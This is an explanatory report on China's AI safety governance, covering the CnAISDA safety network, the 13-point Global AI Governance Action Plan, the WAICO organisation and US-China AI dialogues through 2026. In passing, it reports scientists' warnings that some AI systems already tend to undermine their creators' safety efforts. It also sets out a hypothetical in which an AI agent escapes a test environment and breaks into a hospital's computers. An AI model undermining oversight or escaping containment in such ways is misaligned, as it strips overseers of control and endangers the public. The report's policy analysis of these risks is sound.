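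They also knew their foreign counterparts well. Fu's centre has discussed AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, and Tsinghua CISS had counted 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua scientist, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which later joined CnAISDA, was closely involved in the early meetings.

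The warnings in the dialogues' joint statements became more immediate over time. In Oxford, the scientists wrote about future dangers from uncontrolled development. In Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement that some systems already show a "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The London statement of April 2026 warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

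None of these statements binds a government or a company. They are still fairly good evidence of what the signatories believe, since Yao gave the same warnings in China as abroad and didn't need the subject to build his reputation. They are much weaker evidence of what the officials who later supported CnAISDA believe.

### From competing bids to a coalition

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly at the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI safety campaigner. After the Third Plenum, rumours spread and several groups appeared to compete for the role. New safety institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute appeared. In September 2024 Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research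 Network", which is what CnAISDA's Chinese name means. CnAISDA launched five months later.

The winner was a coalition with eight founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not a founding member, although Zeng appears among CnAISDA's experts.

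CCID is the surprising member because it had done little work on AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or argue for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

### The launch and the founding text

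CnAISDA introduced itself at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue, who chaired the meeting, called the association China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with institutes around the world. More than 60 experts took part, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2025).

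Speakers at the safety institute's launch spent a lot of time on the benefits of AI. The event's theme was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Yao praised DeepSeek's low-cost models before turning to risks, and the head of an industry ministry laboratory described how AI helps farmers, factories, shoppers and doctors. Tegmark, a foreign guest, gave one of the strongest warnings. He wanted powerful AI systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as new medicines do.

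CnAISDA circulated a more ambitious text there. The text proposed making the United Nations the central place for governments to consult on AI, with safety institutes organising dialogue on common risks. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The English version calls on scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but does not mention thresholds. The Chinese companies' Safety Commitments from two months earlier also left out thresholds. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it makes the English text sound closer to British and American practice.

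Fu defended open-source AI in an article for the *South China Morning Post* the day after the launch. She disagreed with Bengio, who had warned of catastrophic risks from openly releasing increasingly powerful models. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. This position is hard to reconcile with CnAISDA's aim of curbing the spread of dangerous models.

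### Two names

CnAISDA's English name describes it as an association for AI "safety and development", while its Chinese name describes it as a research network for AI "development and safety" (发展与安全). Singer and colleagues consider such naming choices clearly strategic. They suggest that the English order may stress safety to foreigners while the Chinese order keeps development first at home, and that the founders may have preferred "association" to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

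The founders used the English name inconsistently, which weakens the case that its word order was planned as a message to foreigners. Fu wrote "network" rather than "association" in her article. The Tsinghua institute's report of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph.

MIRI, an American research organization that wants international limits on advanced AI, has nevertheless accepted the label. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites "China's own AI safety institute" as one sign that China is willing to cooperate. The memo dates the institute's founding to June 2025, four months too late, and does not mention that the institute has no laboratory.

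### How it differs from the British and American institutes

The British institute is a government body with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its English-only website listed ten experts but not their roles. Geopolitechs described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, "not even a concrete organization".

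The British and American institutes differed from CnAISDA mainly in having employees whose job was to test models. By the time of the Paris summit, the two institutes had jointly evaluated systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither could license or ban a model when it was founded. If a foreign official had asked CnAISDA for a test, one of its members would have had to agree to do it.

Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so CnAISDA's structure was less unusual than it looked. But its founding text mentioned existential risk, whereas France and India did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes.

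### What it has done since Paris

CnAISDA's next major public activity came five months later, when it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the first of the conference's main sessions to be explicitly about AI safety. Bengio, Yao and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. AI Frontiers reports that the panels discussed how to verify agreements technically and what risks AI agents could pose to whole systems, ideas that were probably new to many in the audience.

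The plenary made the subject more prominent, but the conference as a whole changed little. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance that year, up from 15 in 2024.

Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, told the plenary that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Fu had already written this, but Huo was the first official to confirm it in public. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the NDRC, an economic planning agency whose main task is growth, might be the sponsor of CnAISDA, China's safety institute. Huo's appearance is consistent with their suggestion but doesn't prove it.

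At WAIC in July 2026, CnAISDA held a smaller closed-door event on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to the Tsinghua institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main kinds of risk. Participants also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have.

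CnAISDA's members did the technical work presented that evening. Yao described evaluation methods from his team at Tsinghua, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature a developer's safety practices are. CnAISDA is not known to have tested an AI model or published research with its own staff.

The association's contact with foreign institutes has consisted mainly of meetings. The closest known technical cooperation was by one of its members, the Beijing Academy, which worked with Singapore on attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. In March 2025 the US government put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but according to AI Frontiers, its unclear legal limits are likely to discourage technical exchange.

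The international network also became less attractive soon after CnAISDA gave China a representative for it, because the United States was losing interest. The American institute's first director resigned shortly after the change of president. The United States had promised the network $11 million, of which $3.8 million was to come through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its functions.

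The July 2026 dialogue was CnAISDA's last publicly reported event as of late 2026. That month, CnAISDA promised to advance research on evaluation and to promote safety standards, but TC260 already had its own working group for such standards. None of Concordia AI's newsletter headlines between May and October mentions CnAISDA, although they cover Framework 3.0, the talks with the United States and WAIC. Headlines are weak evidence of inactivity, and CnAISDA's members remained active under their own names.

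In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Paul Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools to evaluate models and institutes in Beijing define which risks matter. He argues that asking where China's safety institute is may therefore have been the wrong question. But he notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops frontier models itself, and that there is little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

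### Why the state supported it

Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue that CnAISDA's founders and the state had different aims for it. The founders were worried about catastrophic risk and had learned from the British and American institutes what a Chinese body could look like. The researchers believe the state supported it mainly to take part in global discussions of AI. Their study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

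The argument about the founders is stronger, because Yao, Xue and Zeng have a long public record, while the argument about the state depends more on inference. CnAISDA launched at a foreign summit, published in English, promised to represent China and took on no duties that could slow Chinese developers, while the leadership was urging the country to adopt AI faster. This is roughly what one would expect if China wanted international leadership. However, readers cannot check the interviews, and people who helped to found an organisation have reason to describe it as their own achievement.

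Geopolitechs suggests that the association's loose structure may have been less deliberate, and may show only that China's research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. Rival institutions could easily accept a body that represented them all abroad but had no authority over them at home. On this account, the association focused on foreign contact partly because nobody could agree on who should test models in China.

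CnAISDA's lack of resources is also poor evidence that China's leaders don't care about safety, because they assigned some of the domestic work to other bodies, including TC260, the CAC and CAICT.

Singer and colleagues also suggest that CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's April 2025 warning to the Politburo about "unprecedented risks". But the expert who briefed that session was Zheng Nanning, a former university president they do not name among CnAISDA's leading figures. Zheng said at WAIC three months later that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human forecasts and control. If the leadership heard a similar warning in April, that warning may have come from outside CnAISDA.

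China would probably have set up some kind of AI safety institute even without rivalry with the United States. Countries that were not competing for the lead in AI set up their own, and Chinese scientists had been concerned about AI safety since the late 2010s. Rivalry had more influence on the institute's purpose. Exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave Beijing a reason to create a body whose first task was to talk to foreigners, and American suspicion then limited how far it could work with them.

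### What a loose network can do

A network requires almost nothing of the state. It represents China alongside other countries' institutes, spares officials from choosing among Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and imposes no new duties on companies. The founders gain official approval for a subject that was marginal in China a few years ago, along with more invitations and more access to officials. The arrangement does not require the state and the founders to agree on how dangerous AI is.

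CnAISDA can also be useful in an emergency. If the British institute discovered that a new Chinese model helps people make a pathogen, it could download the weights and run its tests without a Chinese partner, but it would need someone in China to contact. People at CnAISDA would understand the problem and know whom to tell at the CAC or the company. CnAISDA cannot order a developer to withdraw a model or even to answer questions, so the response would depend on those officials and the company.

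Unreleased models are harder to evaluate because foreign institutes cannot download them and CnAISDA has no right to examine them. Its members could ask a company for access, but some members build competing models.

The same weakness affects the plans discussed at CnAISDA's 2026 dialogue for countries to accept each other's safety tests. Several people in Shanghai told Alvin Wang Graylin, who was there for WAIC that month, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, without his raising the subject. CnAISDA's scientists could help design such a test and compare results with colleagues abroad. But a foreign result would replace a Chinese one only if the CAC agreed to accept it, and the CAC is not a member of CnAISDA.

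## China's plans for global AI governance

CnAISDA gives Chinese scientists a channel to foreign safety institutes, but the government has put far more diplomatic effort into agreements between states. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Only one of the points is mainly about safety, and most of the others are about giving more countries access to AI. That day Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded a year later.

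### From Bletchley to Paris

The later plans build on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Xi called for human control of AI, tests graded by level of risk, and talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) singles out two other principles, respecting national sovereignty and treating AI as a global public good.

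Xi also opposed exclusive groups and coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI. He was clearly objecting to American policy. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, but the timing was probably a coincidence, since China had arranged the forum long in advance.

In Britain two weeks later, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from a smaller group of governments were more specific. They named as possible severe risks AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, and promised to work on thresholds for these risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join the Seoul statement, and its reasons are unclear.

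China was more active at the United Nations, where it and the United States supported each other's AI resolutions in 2024 despite their rivalry. In March China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. On 1 July the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. That resolution had American support and more than 140 sponsors. It is not binding and does not cover military AI.

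China followed the resolution with its own capacity-building plan and a "group of friends" at the United Nations. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a bloc whose leading members are China and Russia, welcomed the resolution, the plan and the group in September 2025, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The split is poor evidence about each country's commitment to safety, although it made China look more cooperative. Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security, while Vice President Vance warned in his Paris speech against too much regulation. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, Yao Xu (2026) counts Paris among the summits that moved away from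 safety toward development and investment. Many safety researchers also considered the summit a step back.

### Sorting the thirteen points

The table compares how much space the Action Plan gives each subject, using the full text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each point is assigned to one category according to what most of its measures are about, so a point on public services that also mentions security checks counts as development.

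| Main subject | Points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, data, development and capacity building | 1 (opportunities), 2 (innovation), 3 (use in industry), 4 (infrastructure), 5 (open ecosystem), 6 (data), 9 (public services), 12 (capacity building) | 8 |
| Standards and institutions | 8 (standards), 11 (UN commitments), 13 (companies, think tanks and researchers) | 3 |
| Energy and environment | 7 | 1 |
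| Safety | 10 | 1 |

By a looser count, eight of the 13 points mention safety or security, including point 8, on technical standards, and point 9, under which governments would regularly evaluate the AI they use in hospitals, schools and transport. Safety is thus often a secondary subject. Point 11 is borderline because it also covers the gap between rich and poor countries, so one could count nine points on development instead of eight.

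Point 10 contains most of the safety measures. It calls on governments to study risks promptly and agree on a widely accepted framework for managing them. Governments should also grade systems by risk, set up testing and assessment, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Point 10 also calls for more research on making models safer and easier to interpret, stronger data protection during training, and traceability, meaning the ability to trace an AI service's output to its source and identify who misused it.

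Several of these measures would help with frontier risk. For example, if a developer found that its agents could break out of a test environment, a system for sharing threats could warn developers in other countries before their agents did the same. But the plan doesn't set up such a system or name anyone to run it. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, although TC260 had written about both ten months earlier. It also doesn't specify a test result at which a developer should stop. China probably wanted a text that nearly any government could accept, including governments that have no frontier models to test.

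Point 12, on capacity building, proposes one of the most practical safety ideas, platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. A regulator in Indonesia, for example, could then accept a test from Shanghai instead of repeating it. This would help countries without their own laboratories and make it easier for Chinese developers to sell in such countries. The benefit to safety would depend on what the test in Shanghai covered.

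### Beside the American plan

The White House had published its own plan on 23 July 2025. Yao Xu summarises it as a set of actions to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. The two plans differ most in their audience and in their attitude to international rules:

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the American lead and make American technology the global standard | Spread AI and narrow the gap between countries |
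| Audience | Mainly US federal agencies | Governments, companies and researchers everywhere |
| Open models | Encourages them, but leaves the decision to developers | Encourages open-source communities and sharing of "non-sensitive" resources |
| International rules | Resist burdensome rules and counter Chinese influence in the bodies that write them | Use the United Nations as the main channel and existing bodies for standards |
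| Frontier risk | Government tests for cyber and weapons risks; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | General testing, information sharing and emergency response |

The American plan is more specific about frontier risk, as the last row shows, which does not fit the usual contrast between a reckless America and a responsible China. It assigns CAISI, the American evaluation centre, to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities, and it calls for research on interpreting and controlling them. Some of this work directly serves the competition with China, since the plan also has officials check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

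The documents also have different purposes. The American plan gives tasks to agencies that the president controls, while the Chinese plan makes proposals to the rest of the world. The American plan is closer to "AI+", China's domestic programme for spreading AI, and comparing those two would make the countries look more alike.

### When China prepared its plan

There is no official account of when drafting began, but earlier documents show that much of the Action Plan's content was in place before the White House published its own plan. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, notes that the Chinese plan came a few days after the American one but builds on Xi's Initiative of 2023. The drafters also based it on the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In early July 2025,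 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, issued a declaration on AI governance that, like the Action Plan, put the United Nations at the centre.

The World AI Conference had already issued a declaration on global AI governance in 2024, so another text at the July 2025 conference was to be expected.

The date of the American plan was even easier to predict. On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to produce one within 180 days, by 22 July. Chinese officials had six months' notice that an American plan would probably appear just before their conference, so they could have decided in advance to present their own as an alternative. But nothing in the Chinese plan's 13 points responds to a particular American proposal. The evidence supports the claim that rivalry influenced how China presented its plan, but not that China wrote it in three days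 as a reply.

### WAICO in late 2026

Li announced the WAICO proposal in the same speech as the Action Plan. He named invented answers, deepfakes and the spread of AI among the risks and said global governance was too fragmented, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). ANSI reports that the new body was meant to help prevent a few countries or companies from monopolising AI. The proposal fitted awkwardly with the BRICS declaration of three weeks earlier, in which China and its partners rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance, according to Yao Xu. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although its members promise to support the United Nations.

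Xi Jinping promoted the idea of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. On 16 July 2026, ministers and other representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its permanent headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

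The agreement provides for a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may apply to join. SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation's work:

- building capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them;
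- supporting the United Nations, including its Sustainable Development Goals.

The agreement includes safe and trustworthy AI among its general aims, but safety is not one of the three priorities. The mandate also extends to technical standards, according to India's World, a foreign policy magazine. These terms would allow a working group on testing, but the founders did not make it a priority.

Eight more countries signed within weeks, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam at a ceremony on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counted 37 members in August, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population and territory.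 The population figure seems high, because a rough sum of national populations gives about 40 percent, with more than two-fifths of those people in China.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to do so and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to a Xinhua report that day. He also promised to get the organisation running, so it had evidently done little by then. Russia's government accepted the agreement that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The business site Klerk gives 26 November as a date of entry into force, but its report is unclear about whether this applies to the agreement itself or only to the Russian decree.

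### Who joined and who stayed out

No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. The United States objects to the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The EU, which has a binding AI law, has less reason to object to regulation. But in *WAICO emerges* (2026), Hárs, a scholar of international law in Hungary, suggests that this law and Europe's emphasis on human rights fit badly with WAICO, whose founders hardly mentioned human rights. He also complained that the text of the agreement was not public when the governments signed it.

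India's absence is the most damaging to WAICO, which claims to speak for developing countries. Hárs thinks Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European-style rules explain it. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that India had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, in February 2026. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines stayed out of WAICO too.

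The members joined for different reasons. Hárs writes that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice because they owe China for large projects. He may be right, but he offers no evidence that Beijing applied pressure, and many other countries with Chinese loans did not sign. Kenya also helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, so a country can seek training and cheap models from China while still working with Western governments on safety.

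UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch of WAICO and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs notes that he stopped short of explicitly endorsing it. The United Nations has its own bodies to promote, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Action Plan supported both before the General Assembly formally created them.

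### What China gains from developing countries

The most immediate gain for China is customers. Yao Xu reports that in Malaysia, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national laboratory has adapted Zhipu's models for local use. Yao calls this sovereign AI because Malaysia can run the systems on its own territory, but the country still depends on Chinese suppliers for new chips and better models. Once a government has trained its staff on one set of technology, switching is expensive, so early training and aid can affect its purchases for many years.

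The aid is modest so far. At the opening of the 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. Spread across more than 100 countries, that is fewer than ten places per country a year. The proposed cooperation centres with groups such as BRICS and the African Union may matter more if they help governments set up working services.

China also gains support for its positions at the United Nations and in standards bodies. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a declaration in which SCO leaders repeat two Chinese themes, national sovereignty and a balance between development and security. Governments that share those views are less likely to support inspections of Chinese laboratories or international limits on open models.

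Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's AI diplomacy would gain little support without popular Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before WAICO's launch, and the model showed partners what they could gain from cooperation. Beijing therefore has a diplomatic reason to keep capable models open, even if testers find weak safeguards in them.

### Influence or safety

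Critics see the plans as an attempt to gain power over AI rules rather than to reduce risk. *WAICO* (2026), a commentary in the Mexican magazine Expansión, places the organisation among several that China has promoted as alternatives to Western-led institutions. It warns of separate standards for AI safety and liability, and of less international scrutiny when states abuse their own citizens. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* adds that WAICO needs no formal authority to affect how countries use AI. If it trains officials and supplies model rules, many members may adopt Chinese practice without a vote.

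The Action Plan and WAICO's priorities are both consistent with a government that cares only about influence. Eight of the plan's 13 points promote development, WAICO's priorities leave out safety, and neither text requires China to restrain its own developers.

A defender of China's plans can reply that a government can seek influence and safety with the same measures. A country with no trained evaluators cannot tell whether the model in its hospitals is dangerous, so it needs capacity building to use AI safely. Information about accidents is also more useful when it comes from many countries. Influence may even give China a reason to be careful, because a disaster caused by a Chinese model in a member state would damage the reputation that WAICO is meant to build. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) refers to global emergency response, which goes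 somewhat further in this direction than the Action Plan.

The reply shows that the two aims are compatible, but not that China is pursuing both with equal effort. The reply would be more convincing if WAICO spent part of its budget on tests for biological or cyber risks, or if China shared the results of such tests on its own models. Mutual recognition could even do harm if members accepted tests like those China requires for filing a model, which mostly check for forbidden content.

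Sovereignty is the harder problem, and it applies as much to frontier AI as to human rights, the context in which Expansión raises it. If countries agreed to limit dangerous models, each would want to know that the others were complying, which might require inspectors, access to unreleased models or monitoring of data centres. China's emphasis on sovereignty and the American rejection of international control both make such checks difficult to accept. Sharing advice and warnings is much easier to reconcile with both positions.

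Rivalry has made these plans more attractive to China and probably sped them up. American chip controls gave Beijing a grievance that many poorer countries understand, and American refusals in Paris and at the United Nations left it more room to lead. But China was already building international institutions in areas where it felt Western governments had too much power. Hárs compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016, almost seven years before the first chip controls.

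## AI talks between China and the United States

The United States has stayed out of WAICO, so Beijing and Washington have mostly discussed AI risks directly with each other. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they put in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will set up a channel for AI incidents. None of these statements limits what Chinese or American companies may build.

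### Geneva, Beijing and Lima

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats from the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. A senior director of the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

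Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' separate statements on the meeting. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive" and said that open channels on AI risk were part of "responsibly managing competition". China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and emphasised carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. The United States also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

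A second round seemed likely that August, when Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor, visited Beijing. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese side promised one only "at an appropriate time", and Sullivan spoke of working towards it. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) treats the Chinese press release as a commitment to hold one. The Biden administration left office without another round.

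Sullivan later said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it took a "far more laissez-faire" view and showed little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two-year gap in talks is therefore poor evidence that China was avoiding the subject. It is unclear why the two sides failed to meet in late 2024, but after January 2025 American indifference would have been enough to prevent talks.

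The talks produced one substantive result before the change of president. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. China had suspended arms control talks with Washington four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so its willingness to discuss nuclear decisions at all was a small concession.

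The statement probably involved few other concessions. The United States had already adopted a similar policy for its forces in 2022, and there was no sign that Beijing wanted software to launch its missiles. The statement also doesn't define control. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning might follow an AI system's recommendation without questioning it and still formally make the decision. Neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

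### How the talks restarted in 2026

The Trump administration's interest in AI talks with China revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model. Officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May because the model had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit. A rival's progress had made the danger more credible, as theory suggests it can, although governments also want something to announce when a president visits.

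Chips seem to have played a fairly small part in the discussions in May. Fudan University quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips "because they chose not to". If these accounts are right, Beijing did not make the AI talks conditional on better access to American chips.

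Expectations were modest on both sides. In Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, a Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow work in areas such as safety evaluation, joint exercises and incident communication. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks, as saying that the two governments had common interests but did not trust each other.

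On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers only trade until the last sentence, which says only that the teams discussed AI-related issues. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

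Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. This is consistent with the record of Geneva, but it shows that responsibility had moved from diplomats to trade negotiators. He Lifeng is far more senior than the diplomats who led the Chinese side in 2024, but he must divide his attention between AI, tariffs and rare earths, and a quarrel over either of the other two could now disrupt the AI talks.

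The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, had urged both delegations to discuss how humans might lose control of frontier models. The delegations appear to have covered at least part of this topic. According to Arab48, Bessent said before the summit that the subjects included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the results included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports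 that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments did not fully agree on terminology. The White House said that both sides would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". China's own statement called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Reuters reported that China said only that it valued the U.S. use of the new term. The difference is mostly about politeness to Trump, but it might matter if officials later had to decide whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot should be discussed through a channel for super intelligence.

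China publicly called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure for the channel, but experts' proposals suggest roughly how it could work. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a Chinese developer's test environment and breaks into the computers of an American hospital:

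1. The developer notices the escape and tells Chinese officials.
2. The officials decide whether it is serious enough to report to Washington.
3. A contact point in Beijing tells its American counterpart which system escaped, what it is doing and whether the developer can stop it.
4. American officials warn the hospital and send back what they can see from their side.
5. The two contact points stay in touch until the agent has stopped.

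Without the message, the Americans might see only an intrusion from China and mistake it for a state attack. The Tsinghua scholar in Concordia AI's newsletter warns of this kind of misreading.

Chinese officials can't warn Washington about an AI accident that a company hasn't disclosed, and getting companies to report accidents, the first step, may be the hardest to guarantee. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. China was still preparing such rules in late 2026.

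Experts also disagree about the threshold in the second step. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably meet it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would provide earlier warnings, but it might produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them carefully.

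Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She wants a message to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes keeping the channel for shared risks such as malfunctions, theft and misuse by non-state groups, and handling attacks by either state elsewhere. But nobody may know at first whether an intrusion is an accident, a crime or a government operation, so a useful channel would have to accept reports before the cause was known.

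The White House fact sheet also doesn't name the agencies that would run the channel or the types of incident that would activate it, according to Arab48. The channel had no starting date either, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. On the Chinese side, CnAISDA has the contacts for this but would first need its own staff.

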